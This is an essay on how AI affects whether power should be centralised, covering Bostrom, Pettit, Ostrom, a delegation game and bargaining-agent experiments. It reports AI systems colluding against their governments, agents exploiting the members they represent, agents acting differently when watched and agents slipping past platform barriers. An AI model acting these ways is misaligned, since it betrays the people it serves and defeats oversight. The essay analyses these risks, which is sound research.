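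Suppose any authority has a 10 per cent chance of turning bad. With one authority, the whole world has a 10 per cent chance of bad government. With ten independent ones, the chance that all turn bad is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Ten are much safer if the others can contain a bad one, but much more dangerous if a single bad one can destroy everybody. The vulnerable world argument and the argument from error correction conflict mainly on this point, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors.

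AI could weaken the case for many authorities by making that kind of destruction easier and by making the authorities less independent. If all ten relied on the same model, and that model had a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that corrupted every authority using it, the chance that all ten turned bad would be at least 5 per cent.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and later generations may reject values that almost everyone now holds. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and other countries could see the results before they decided. A world authority that opposed women's suffrage could have prevented this. This argument for many authorities relies on the assumption that people learn about values partly by living under different arrangements.

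A single authority could allow such differences, and Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, but those societies would depend on its permission. Unlike a human ruler, who eventually dies, an AI system could also go on applying the values in its original training. But leaving many powers to compete doesn't reliably protect values either, because competition favours whatever helps a society win, even if its members would rather live differently.

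A further objection applies even to an authority that makes no mistakes. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave has no control over whether he does. Similarly, the mediator's operator would dominate the factory town if it could bias settlements and the residents had no way to stop it, even if it never did so. Anyone who thinks that only actual interference reduces freedom will reject Pettit's definition. Whichever view is right, AI could let an authority interfere with far more people without their noticing.

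The concern about domination supports checks on authorities more than it supports having many of them. Ten local bosses can dominate the people in their own districts as thoroughly as one emperor could. Pettit accepts that a state may coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control over what it does, so a world government under effective popular control might meet his standard. But citizens would have to keep that control even after machines took over work that citizens could once refuse to do.

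Automation also makes a bad authority harder to remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who hand decisions to AI may keep ways to regain power, such as the right to take decisions back, a replacement system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Their loss of power becomes permanent when they have no realistic way to restore their influence.

A city could pass this test by keeping a second mediation system running, along with staff who know how to use it. A singleton is much harder to replace, since Bostrom's definition includes the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy. He thinks surveillance and mind control could keep one in place forever. Its citizens might still change its policies from within if it were a democracy whose automated systems respected election results. AI probably strengthens this argument for many authorities more than any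 other, because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might have stopped obeying.

### Close rivals leave less time for safety

Keeping several AI companies equally strong seems to protect against an authority that nobody can stop, but Cotra sees a conflict between this and preventing a takeover by AI itself. A tighter race leaves companies with less time to make their systems reliable and to test whether they can control them.

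Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. A can spend up to three months testing a new model and still release it first. If the two are level, every week A spends on testing puts it a week behind. But the same lead could let A overpower everyone else once AI greatly speeds up research.

Equal rivals are not a dependable check on each other. Cotra warns that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals their makers never intended, they might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems' goals differed. She also thinks it would be hard to keep companies at exactly the same level. A single project would have no rivals to race, so it could take as long as it liked, but no outsider would be strong enough to make it use the time for safety.

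The choice therefore depends partly on which danger seems larger. People who mainly fear that AI will escape human control have more reason to want a leader far enough ahead to slow down, provided it would use the time well, while those who mainly fear what the leader would do with obedient AI have more reason to want close rivals. Rivals could in principle gain time without putting one of them in charge by agreeing to slow down together, though each would need to be able to check that the others were complying.

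Cotra is more interested in making companies sell any model they use internally, and in training models to obey the law instead of the company. The sales requirement would stop one company from keeping the strongest AI to itself. But it would also help that company's rivals keep up, which might bring back some of the pressure to hurry.

### Central control of a few dangers

A world authority could have limited powers. Bostrom's vulnerable world argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everybody strongly opposes, and to settle conflicts between states that could otherwise devastate civilisation. He says the authority need not be able to make states cooperate on other matters. It could forbid anyone to make a pandemic virus but let a factory and its neighbours settle the factory's emissions between themselves. Communities like the ones Ostrom studied could keep running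 their own fisheries.

The experiments with teams give this idea modest support. The safety lead could overrule the other programmers on safety, but they still built their own parts of the program. In the overnight computing test, some leaders could not change any jobs and only advised the other agents, which had instructions to follow the advice. Those teams still did better than teams without a leader. The rule requiring the personal assistants to read their messages put no agent in charge of the others.

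An authority with a narrow purpose may still need broad powers. It would have to watch everyone to find the one person assembling a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a system built for that could also find dissidents. Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency. By Pettit's standard, people would be less free even before it was used, unless they had real control over when the authority could switch it on.

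Narrow control is more realistic when a danger depends on something scarce. Inspectors can monitor uranium enrichment plants without monitoring private homes. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Training a frontier AI model is similar to enriching uranium because it takes large numbers of chips, and few companies own that many. But an authority controlling the use of open-weight models would have to monitor far more people.

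## Competing centres and the right to leave

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, collected evidence that people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal often set limits on its use themselves and keep to them. According to the conventional theory, they need a single outside authority to set those limits. The theory reasons that a fisher who takes an extra catch keeps all of it but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so without outside limits everyone takes too much and the resource is ruined.

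### Talk, fines and irrigation canals

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied the problem in a laboratory experiment. In the version of the game with the strongest temptation, eight players each had 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token the more the group put in. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the shared resource. In theory, selfish players would put in a total of 64 and get 39 per cent of the best possible yield. Real players did worse, as the first row of the table shows. The other rows show results for groups that could talk, pay to fine each other, or do both.

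| What the players could do | Share of the best possible yield | After fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only invest | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Players did worse with fines alone than with no fines, because they spent so much on punishing each other. Talking helped even though nothing forced anyone to keep a promise. When another researcher simply told players the best total, their behaviour changed for only one round, so the promises probably mattered more than the information. The last row covers only groups that voted for fines, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

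Field studies support the same conclusion. Ostrom describes Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. The farmers often built their dams from mud, trees and stones, while many of the government's systems used modern engineering. After Lam allowed for differences in terrain and size, the farmers' systems were still in better repair, delivered more water and produced bigger harvests.

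Ostrom found eight features in most of the systems that had lasted for generations, although she could not find one set of rules behind them all. Everyone knows who may use the resource. Farmers who receive more water do more of the maintenance, and the rules suit local conditions. Most users can help to change the rules. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and a cheap local forum settles disputes. The government respects the group's right to organise. In large systems, small groups belong to bigger ones, which deal with problems between the small groups.

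None of these features is a right to leave, which is hard to use when your land lies beside the canal. Leaving mattered more in Ostrom's work on American cities. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge the many small police forces around large cities. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) recalls that her team studied 80 metropolitan areas and found policing more efficient in those with many forces, although crime laboratories and radio services worked better with only a few providers. Residents who disliked their town's services could move to another town, and a small town could change its contractor, but a neighbourhood inside a big city had neither option.

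Ostrom thought the conventional theory still fitted the oceans and the atmosphere, whose users cannot all meet and have little reason to trust each other. In field studies, size alone did not seem to be the obstacle. Lam found no link between the number of farmers and performance in systems with up to 475 farmers, and in a study of Indian forests, small groups were less able to pay for monitoring than medium-sized ones. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) considers Ostrom's framework for societies of AI agents but chooses another that covers more of the institutions a whole society needs.

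### Why a centre can afford to lose a member

AI agents could form and leave groups much faster than farmers can. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) ask when the threat of leaving is enough to keep a group's leader honest.

Suppose 30 households each need an AI system to negotiate for them, and running one costs κ = 1 unit per round. A household can pay for its own, or it can join a group of m households that share one system at a cost of κ/m each. One household, the centre, runs the system and makes the decisions. Every other member loses ℓ = 0.6 units a round by giving up control, perhaps because the centre knows less about its needs. Joining an honest centre is worthwhile if the saving covers that loss:

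κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, which means m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

With these values m must be at least 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three households.

The centre may be dishonest. For instance, it could trade away one member's interests for favours to itself, gaining d = 0.4 units a round while that member loses the same amount. Members can leave only after every L = 5 rounds, and after each round the interaction continues with probability δ = 0.99. The centre therefore expects to gain 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or 1.96 units, before the member can leave.

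Let α be the probability that the member notices and leaves. If that happens, the centre's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. The loss starts only if the interaction survives the first five rounds, which has a probability of δ^L. When both the expected loss and the expected gain are multiplied by 1 − δ to simplify them, exploiting the member does not pay if

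αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δ^L).

The table assumes that the member is certain to notice and leave (α = 1).

| Group size, including the centre | Member's gain per round from joining an honest centre | Centre's total gain from exploiting one member | Centre's total loss when that member leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
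| 8 | 0.28 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A bigger group is more attractive to join, but each member matters less to the centre. Groups of three to seven are both worth joining and small enough for the threat of leaving to work. For n households, the possible number of centres q is therefore

n/7 rounded up ≤ q ≤ n/3 rounded down.

Thirty households need between five and ten centres. A single centre for all 30 would do best by exploiting 23 of the 29 other members and letting them leave, which would reduce the group to seven, including the centre.

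The limit tightens quickly in larger groups because the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the group's size. Suppose 10,000 households share a system that costs $1 million a round, and the other values stay the same. The threat of leaving works only if the centre gains less than about 19 cents a round from exploiting a household.

Longer lock-in reduces the largest safe group size, because the centre collects more before anyone can leave and the loss comes later. If members could leave after every round, groups of up to 16 households would be safe. With ten rounds between opportunities to leave, the limit is five, and with twenty it is three. Weaker detection also lowers the limit. If a member has only an even chance of noticing and leaving, the limit is five households, and at one chance in four it is four. If lock-in lasts twenty rounds and detection is only an even chance, the limit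 is two households, which is too few to be worth joining, so no number of centres would work.

### Thirty agents choose their leaders

These conditions determine which groups could work, but not whether anyone would form them. To test that, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the game with 30 agents built on GPT-6 Luna, each instructed to maximise its own payoff. Five runs started with one centre in charge of all the agents. In the other five, all the agents started independent and could volunteer to lead or choose whether to join the one volunteer selected at random. Each run lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. After every epoch, agents could change groups, stop leading or start a new group. Exploited members always noticed and had to leave.

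| Result | One centre at the start | Everyone independent at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time spent being exploited, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from joining together | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres of a viable size existed in 117 of the 200 epochs, and every run had such epochs under both starting conditions. But this count is based only on size, so it doesn't show that these centres treated their members well. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, their centres exploited members, the members left, and new groups formed. Agents spent most of their time outside groups of three to seven.

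Sharing costs saved the agents money, but the centres took nearly all of the savings. In four of the five runs that started with one centre, the centres' share exceeded 100 per cent, which means that members as a whole would have done better on their own. Members gained slightly in all five runs that started with independent agents. This suggests that the starting arrangement matters, but five pairs of runs are too few to show how much.

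GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, also faced 1,988 decisions that Luna's centres had faced, with the same information. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of them and Luna in 31.8 per cent. Both almost always volunteered to lead when they had the chance. Even in groups of three to seven, where exploitation brings no net gain under the formula, Sol exploited a new member 31 per cent of the time and Luna 21 per cent. But when Luna did exploit, it chose a larger share of its members than Sol did.

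The comparison shows that the same authority can be used quite differently depending on which model holds it. It does not show how a society of Sol agents would behave, because Sol's choices had no effect on the game. If they had, Sol's members might have abandoned it, or other Sol agents might have learned to avoid large groups. Two models are also too few to establish that more capable models exploit people more.

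### Why the threat of leaving failed

The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations centres could recruit new members and former members could return. An agent that left a centre could not rejoin immediately, but it had a 50% chance of regaining that option before each later choice of group.

In 440 decisions, Sol exploited a new member and Luna did not. Luna's written explanations in these cases were mostly about the higher costs a smaller group would face, while Sol's were mostly about other agents filling the empty places. A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its decision, but Sol's argument is correct if replacements arrive quickly enough.

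Suppose a new member arrives one epoch after the old one leaves. The centre then pays a higher share for only five rounds, and exploitation fails to pay only if

αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d.

With the same values as before, the largest group that meets this condition has two members, too few to be worth joining. A group of three would be safe only if the place stayed empty for at least 14 rounds, or almost three epochs. Certain detection and compulsory departure are therefore a weak punishment when the centre can soon find somebody else.

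Centres could recruit more easily because agents could see how large each group was but not how its centre had treated other members. A centre could exploit one agent and then attract another that had no reason to distrust it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that reputation, audits, legal penalties or members leaving together could keep larger groups honest, but the simulations did not include any of these.

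The agents also could not talk, agree on rules or fine a centre. Their situation was closer to the first row of Ostrom's laboratory results than to an irrigation system in Nepal. The simulations are therefore evidence about leaving on its own, not about the self-government she studied, in which hundreds of farmers can restrain each other without anyone moving away. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", or leaving, from "voice", which includes complaining and trying to change an organisation from within. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo show that, in theory, complaints could rise or fall as an industry's structure changes, so we cannot assume that more competition will bring more of both exit and voice.

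The game's cost-sharing also fits a cooperative better than a company. When one household leaves a cooperative of 10,000, the others each pay slightly more. A company that makes a fixed profit from each customer loses all of that profit when the customer leaves. Suppose exploiting a customer brings in as much per round as the ordinary profit from that customer. With the same δ and L, and if nobody replaces those who leave, a chance of just over 5 per cent that the customer notices and leaves would deter a company of any size.

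A company's customers then face two main problems. Like the people with weaker agents in Project Deal, they may not notice that they are getting worse prices. Even if they notice and leave, a growing company may gain new customers faster than it loses old ones.

Some other assumptions in the game make leaving look easier than it would be. A household can always return to running its own system for 1 unit a round, but a real town that has relied on AI for years may have nobody left who can do the work. Centres in the game also cannot seize property, block a departure or buy up their rivals. The game omits everyone outside the groups. A centre could treat its members well while helping them pollute a neighbouring town, whose residents could not protect themselves by leaving the centre because they never belonged to it. And if all the centres run on similar models, they could behave so alike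 that members would be treated no differently after moving.

### What leaving a real provider would take

Switching to another AI provider can be difficult even when the contract allows it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how a person who changes assistants loses the old one's memory of them and has to teach the new one the same preferences. If the conversations were intimate, the loss may be emotional as well as practical.

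AI should reduce other obstacles to switching. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out, agents can convert records into a new format and test connections to other software. But a business may still stay with its provider because it cannot make its suppliers and customers change networks too. Agents help somewhat by making it easier to use several networks at once, so they don't all have to switch on the same day.

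European law already provides some of the necessary rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists Article 20 of the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law), the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act as creating or strengthening rights to obtain data, transfer it or connect to a platform. But neither portability, which lets people take their data elsewhere, nor interoperability, which lets different systems work together, necessarily lets someone's agent operate an account that the person already has. A platform could hand over all of a customer's data and still ban the customer's agent from logging in, so *Delegation Rights* treats permission for agents to operate accounts as a separate right that people would also need.

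People may also need to move services between systems, as well as data. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) includes this ability, called application portability. Suppose a local firm has built the town's mediator on a large company's agent platform. It has connected the mediator to the land registry, tested it on pollution disputes and built up a record of settlements. The company can then raise its fees, because starting again elsewhere would cost the firm even more. A firm that expects this will invest less in the first place.

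Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models portability as a remedy. A promise never to raise fees would not allow for changes in the platform's costs, and the platform may also need to restrict an agent that has become unsafe. A right to leave with the relevant records lets the platform change its terms but stops it from taking everything the developer has built. Xie finds that a platform might offer this right voluntarily, because developers who feel secure build more, which gives the platform more activity to charge fees on.

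The platform's interests and society's still differ. When a developer leaves, the platform's loss may be a gain for the developer or a rival, so the platform may allow too little portability. It could also allow too much if moving duplicates work or creates security problems that partly burden others. Xie's results come from a theoretical model of developers, so they do not show how often either happens or how much protection ordinary users would get.

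A right to export records is of little use if the new provider ignores them. If a firm can take 90 per cent of its records and the new platform gives credit for only a third of those, the firm keeps 30 per cent of their value. Xie notes that current standards let agents on different systems read each other's messages but do not transfer a reputation or a user's permission to move private memory. They also do not guarantee that an agent will work as well on the new platform. A good record may be out of date once the underlying model changes. The new platform therefore has to check that a record is genuine, current and relevant to the task, and that the firm has permission to use it.

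Changing the town's mediator means transferring its files, which include the lowest payment each household would accept. The factory would gain a great deal if they leaked in the process. The residents also cannot change mediators alone, because the factory has to use the same one. If the present mediator favours the factory, the factory will want to keep it. An effective right to leave would have to let either side require a new mediator on reasonable grounds, much as the court in Québec made the parties choose a new arbitrator.

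Portability rules that make it easier to leave one provider also make it easier to join another, so a provider that mistreats its customers can replace them sooner. In the delegation model, letting members leave after every round raises the safe group size from seven to sixteen if their places stay empty, but the safe size is only two if somebody fills each place one round later.

Rules on portability would work better if information about providers were also freely available. Households could compare their settlements with those that similar households got through other mediators, which would make exploitation easier to notice. An independent body could publish why customers left and what auditors found. A mediator with a bad record would then take longer to replace the households it lost, so each departure would do it more harm.

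## Personal AI agents that bargain for their owners

Households that share an AI system have to trust whoever runs it. If each household had its own agent, the agents could deal with one another directly, and people might need fewer shared decision-makers of any kind. Krier thinks personal agents, each representing one person in negotiations and transactions, could take over much of the work that planners and regulators do now.

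The idea rests on Coase's argument about pollution. If the law is clear about who holds which rights, and bargaining takes no time, effort or money, the parties will settle on the arrangement worth most to them in total, because from any other arrangement they could switch to it and share the gain. Coase meant this as a theoretical benchmark, not a description of real disputes.

Krier expects agents to make bargaining so easy that people could strike deals over very small things. A delivery truck's agent could see that one street charges more for diesel fumes and instantly decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour went into labour, the street's agents could drop the price to let her car through. The state would still have to define rights, enforce contracts and prevent harms that nobody can bargain over, such as the release of a man-made pathogen.

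### A developer and five households

Krier's harder case is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. Suppose five households each have the right to block it. The lowest payments they would accept are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, which add up to $150,000. The building is worth $400,000 to the developer, so everyone could gain from a deal.

If the developer approaches the households one at a time, each has a reason to sign last. Once the other four have accepted their minimums, which total $130,000, the household that would have settled for $20,000 can hold out for up to $270,000. If several households wait to be last, nobody signs.

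Krier's remedy is for the households to pool their agents. Each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. The payment has to be at least $50,000, or one household would refuse, so the developer pays $250,000 in total. The table shows what happens if the household with the $20,000 minimum enters different figures while the others are honest.

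| Figure it enters | Payment to each household | Developer's total | Does the deal go through? | Its gain above $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | Yes | $30,000 |
| $45,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | Yes | $30,000 |
| $70,000 | $70,000 | $350,000 | Yes | $50,000 |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 | No | $0 |

Such a pool reduces the gain from overstating but does not eliminate it. Krier writes that honesty is the best strategy because overstating can kill the deal and does not increase the payment, but this is only partly right. A false figure below $50,000 changes nothing, while one of $70,000 raises everyone's payment, including that of the household that lied. Each extra dollar that the household demands for itself costs the developer five, so the household can get at most $80,000, compared with $270,000 for signing last. With a hundred households, each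 extra dollar would cost the developer a hundred.

Paying everyone the same also blocks some good deals. If the building were worth only $220,000, the developer could pay each household its own minimum and still gain $70,000, but would lose money paying the pool's $250,000. The software could exclude the highest minimum and set everyone's payment at $40,000, but the fifth household would then have to accept less than its minimum and would lose its veto.

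### Taxing the price people name

Krier suggests reducing the voting weight of households that keep naming absurd prices, or charging them a tax of the kind the economist Arnold Harberger proposed. In the usual version, owners state what their property is worth, pay a percentage of that value each year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Overstating the value raises the tax, while an owner who understates it may have to sell for less than the property is worth to them.

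In the developer's case, each household would state a price for its consent and pay tax on that price. Suppose a household sees a one-in-20 chance each year that a developer will pay its price. Asking for an extra $1,000 brings in at most $50 a year on average. A 5 per cent tax on the extra $1,000 also comes to $50, so the household gains nothing by overstating its price. At 2 per cent the extra tax is only $20, so some overstatement is still profitable. At 10 per cent the household does better by understating, and may have to live beside a building it doesn't want. The right rate depends on how often developers make offers, and no ordinary rate would deter a household from overstating if it knows a developer is ready to buy its consent.

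Krier would also make households that block a project compensate people who lose out as a result, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. This takes away part of the households' right to refuse, and someone has to estimate how much rent the tenants would have saved. Agents could instead find these tenants and organise them to add their own money to the developer's offer. If the building is worth $220,000 to the developer, another $30,000 from the tenants would meet the pool's price, and the households would keep their right to refuse.

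Krier says that agents could also negotiate with an equal vote for each person, regardless of wealth, and considers this essential for community values such as neighbourhood character. But his developer example is also about neighbourhood character, and he resolves it with prices. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the agents start negotiating, whether they will settle a dispute by price or by equal vote.

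### Equal budgets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest using prices without letting rich people outbid everyone else. In one of their examples, two people's agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a currency meant for agents. The agent that gave way can later spend this currency on something that matters more to its owner. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people would have equal purchasing power in these negotiations if each person's agent started with the same amount.

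The proposal adapts an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised to define a fair distribution of resources. The result is fair if it passes his envy test, in which nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and remaining money than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ana's agent books a flat by the beach for 60, and Ben's books one in town for 30, which leaves Ana with 40 credits and Ben with 70. The result passes if neither would rather have the other's flat and remaining credits.

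Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may get more out of the same budget, and that the auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one. A fair distribution can also have a lower total value than an unfair one. Their auction would allocate shared resources such as computing power and access to data, so people would still have unequal wages and property. They would regulate the sale of credits for money. Without rules, people short of cash might sell their credits to richer people, and the equal start would not last long.

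### What happens when many agents trade

All of these schemes assume that agents can find worthwhile deals. In an essay on why an agent economy needs money, Imas and Krishnan describe a simple test in which they gave each language-model agent one good and told it to obtain a different one. Each agent could take one action in each of several rounds.

Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12 the success rate fell below 50 per cent. To swap directly, an agent must find another that has what it wants and wants what it has. The number of possible pairs rises from one with two agents to 66 with twelve. A central planner with information about everyone helped only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs did not help much either. The agents never began to use the IOUs as money, although the models could explain in conversation why this would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan added money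 and a frictionless exchange where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100 per cent, though a real exchange would have friction.

In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the same two writers then simulated a market in which customers look for contractors. AI found better matches when it read customers' own descriptions of what they wanted than when it relied on standard forms. But once every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, and the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 per cent. Total welfare fell by 88 per cent, though adding prices recovered most of the loss.

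The size of that fall depends on the simulation's assumptions, but employers already face a similar problem. *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that cheap, customised job applications can flood them and make it harder to choose the right candidate. A reader commenting on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, objects that some transaction costs are useful for this reason. An application that took a day to write is better evidence of interest than one an agent sent in a second.

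Both experiments support Krier's confidence in prices more than his hope that order will emerge from the bottom up. The agents did not create a market themselves and traded well only after someone built one. Someone still has to run an exchange, though it is much less controlling than a planner because it lets each agent decide what to buy.

### When one side has the better agent

Some agents will bargain better than others even on a well-run exchange. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real cars, homes and electronic devices. The seller's agent was given an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent its owner's budget. When only the seller used a weaker model, the seller received 7 to 14 per cent less than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. When only the buyer used a weaker model, the buyer paid 1 to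 2 per cent more.

The weaker agents also made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Buyers' agents generally won smaller discounts on the same goods when they had more to spend. All these models are now old. No real owners took part, so the experiment could not show whether owners would have noticed these problems.

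The agents in Project Deal had real owners, employees whose belongings they traded. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two runs it randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Items sold for about $20 on average.

| Measure | Effect of having the stronger model |
| --- | --- |
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
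| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, against 4.06 with the weaker model |

The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller and $38 when the weaker one was. Anthropic later showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker one's. That split could easily be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. People might notice the difference more readily if the sums were larger, but they would rarely have a second agent's results for comparison.

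Evidence conflicts on whether a skilful owner can make up for a weaker model. Imas, Lee and Misra found that people vary a good deal in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to do what they want (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025). According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), results in that study varied more when agents negotiated than when people negotiated for themselves. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

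Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' rankings on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents negotiate differently when their user is present, so watching an agent may not reveal how it behaves alone.

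Krier expects inequality between agents to shrink as the technology gets cheaper, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments or charities could provide basic agents, much as states provide public defenders. Governments could also issue vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, or give everyone the same amount of computing credit to spend as they like. With credits, officials wouldn't have to decide which uses are essential.

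The comparison with phones is imperfect because a phone works just as well if your neighbour has a better one, while a bargaining agent's results depend on the agent it faces. *The Coasean Singularity?* gives reasons to expect that good agents will be cheap and reasons to expect that they will be expensive. Copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep prices low. But if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. A free agent might then be good enough for a dispute over parking but badly outmatched by the developer's agent. The gains from extra computing power should eventually diminish, though nobody knows how soon.

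*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, in which credentials would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. A company with an excellent agent would have little reason to accept that limit unless the law required it. The paper adds that inequality between agents may be no worse than the inequalities people already live with. Rich people can already hire better lawyers, and a free AI agent could greatly help someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer.

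### Wealth and political power

Even if everyone had an equally good agent, some owners would still be richer than others, and a poor household might accept a low price for its consent because it needs the money. Krier replies that agents would at least let poor people organise. He points out that a polluter today can more easily get away with building something monstrous in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if it does more harm in the favela. With agents, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

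Pooling helps poorer people who have richer neighbours. The $10,000 household in the example receives $50,000 because the household with the highest minimum sets the payment for all. But if all five households were poor and would accept $10,000 each, the developer would pay only $50,000 in total, a fifth of what it pays in the example for the same harm. Agents would make that bargain faster and more transparent, but they wouldn't make it less unequal.

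Governments differ from other bargaining parties because no one can hold them to a deal. Krier takes this objection from Daron Acemoglu's work on the "political Coase theorem", the idea that people could bargain with those in power as a factory bargains with its neighbours. Suppose a monopoly brings a ruler $30 million a year and costs the citizens $100 million. If the citizens paid the ruler $50 million a year to give it up, both would gain. But the ruler could take the money and bring the monopoly back the next year. The citizens, in turn, might stop paying if the ruler lost power by giving up the monopoly. Neither side can trust the other's promise, because no court has the authority over the ruler to enforce it.

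Krier calls this a tricky challenge and offers two countermeasures. Public records of what agents have agreed would make it politically riskier for a government to take what people own. AI could also audit spending, look for corruption and settle disputes, which would make power harder to abuse. These measures would help in a country whose courts and voters can already punish officials, but much less where the ruler controls the auditing systems or where automation has replaced the officials who might have acted on the findings.

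Agents make it easier to negotiate a promise, but Acemoglu's problem is that the promise isn't binding. Krier suggests automated escrow for small payments, so that a truck's clean-air fee, for example, could be set aside before the truck enters the street, but a government cannot put its future use of power in escrow. Another reader commenting on Krier's essay worries that private parties with stronger agents could escape enforcement too, by cheating the payment system and then bribing the regulator.

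### Whoever runs the marketplace

A company that runs the platform where agents bargain could gain a good deal of power over the bargains. *The Coasean Singularity?* distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which people take from one platform to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes.

| | Bring-your-own agent | Bowling-shoe agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
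| Who controls it | The user | The platform |
| Main advantages | Follows the user's preferences; compares offers across sites | Easy to use; has the platform's own data and tools |
| Main risks | Platforms may slow or block it; costs the user money and effort | May steer users towards what suits the platform; hard to take elsewhere |

Agents that users bring to a platform save it computing costs and some liability, but they also make it harder for the platform to steer customers and keep them from leaving. By autumn 2025, platforms were already trying to keep outside agents away through lawsuits, stricter terms of service and files that tell automated visitors what they may do. Some agents can get round these barriers by browsing as a person would. Platforms can fairly object that outside agents use data the platforms paid to collect and protect.

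*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. This seems plausible when users bring their own agents. But if a marketplace admits only its own agents, one company may control thousands of personal agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* therefore calls for regulators to require interoperability, prevent companies from shutting out rivals, and keep large companies from shaping the rules to protect themselves.

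An operator could leak what it learns even if it admits every agent. If the developer obtained the five households' minimums, it could offer each household only its minimum, and would save $100,000 if all of them accepted. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that would combine people's preferences without revealing them. He also hopes that users will abandon disloyal agents, but this is less convincing for exchanges, because a household that wants to leave one needs the other side to move too, as does a town that wants a new mediator.

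Cryptography would protect the figures, but the operator would still apply the rules and might also write them. Someone has to decide which households count as neighbours, when a household has exaggerated often enough to lose voting weight, and how much a blocked building would have saved its tenants. If the software ignored the highest figure, the developer would pay $200,000 instead of $250,000 and one household would lose its veto, even if every agent had bargained perfectly. The residents could vote on such rules themselves and hire a company only to run the software, though a company that favoured developers could still break the rules.

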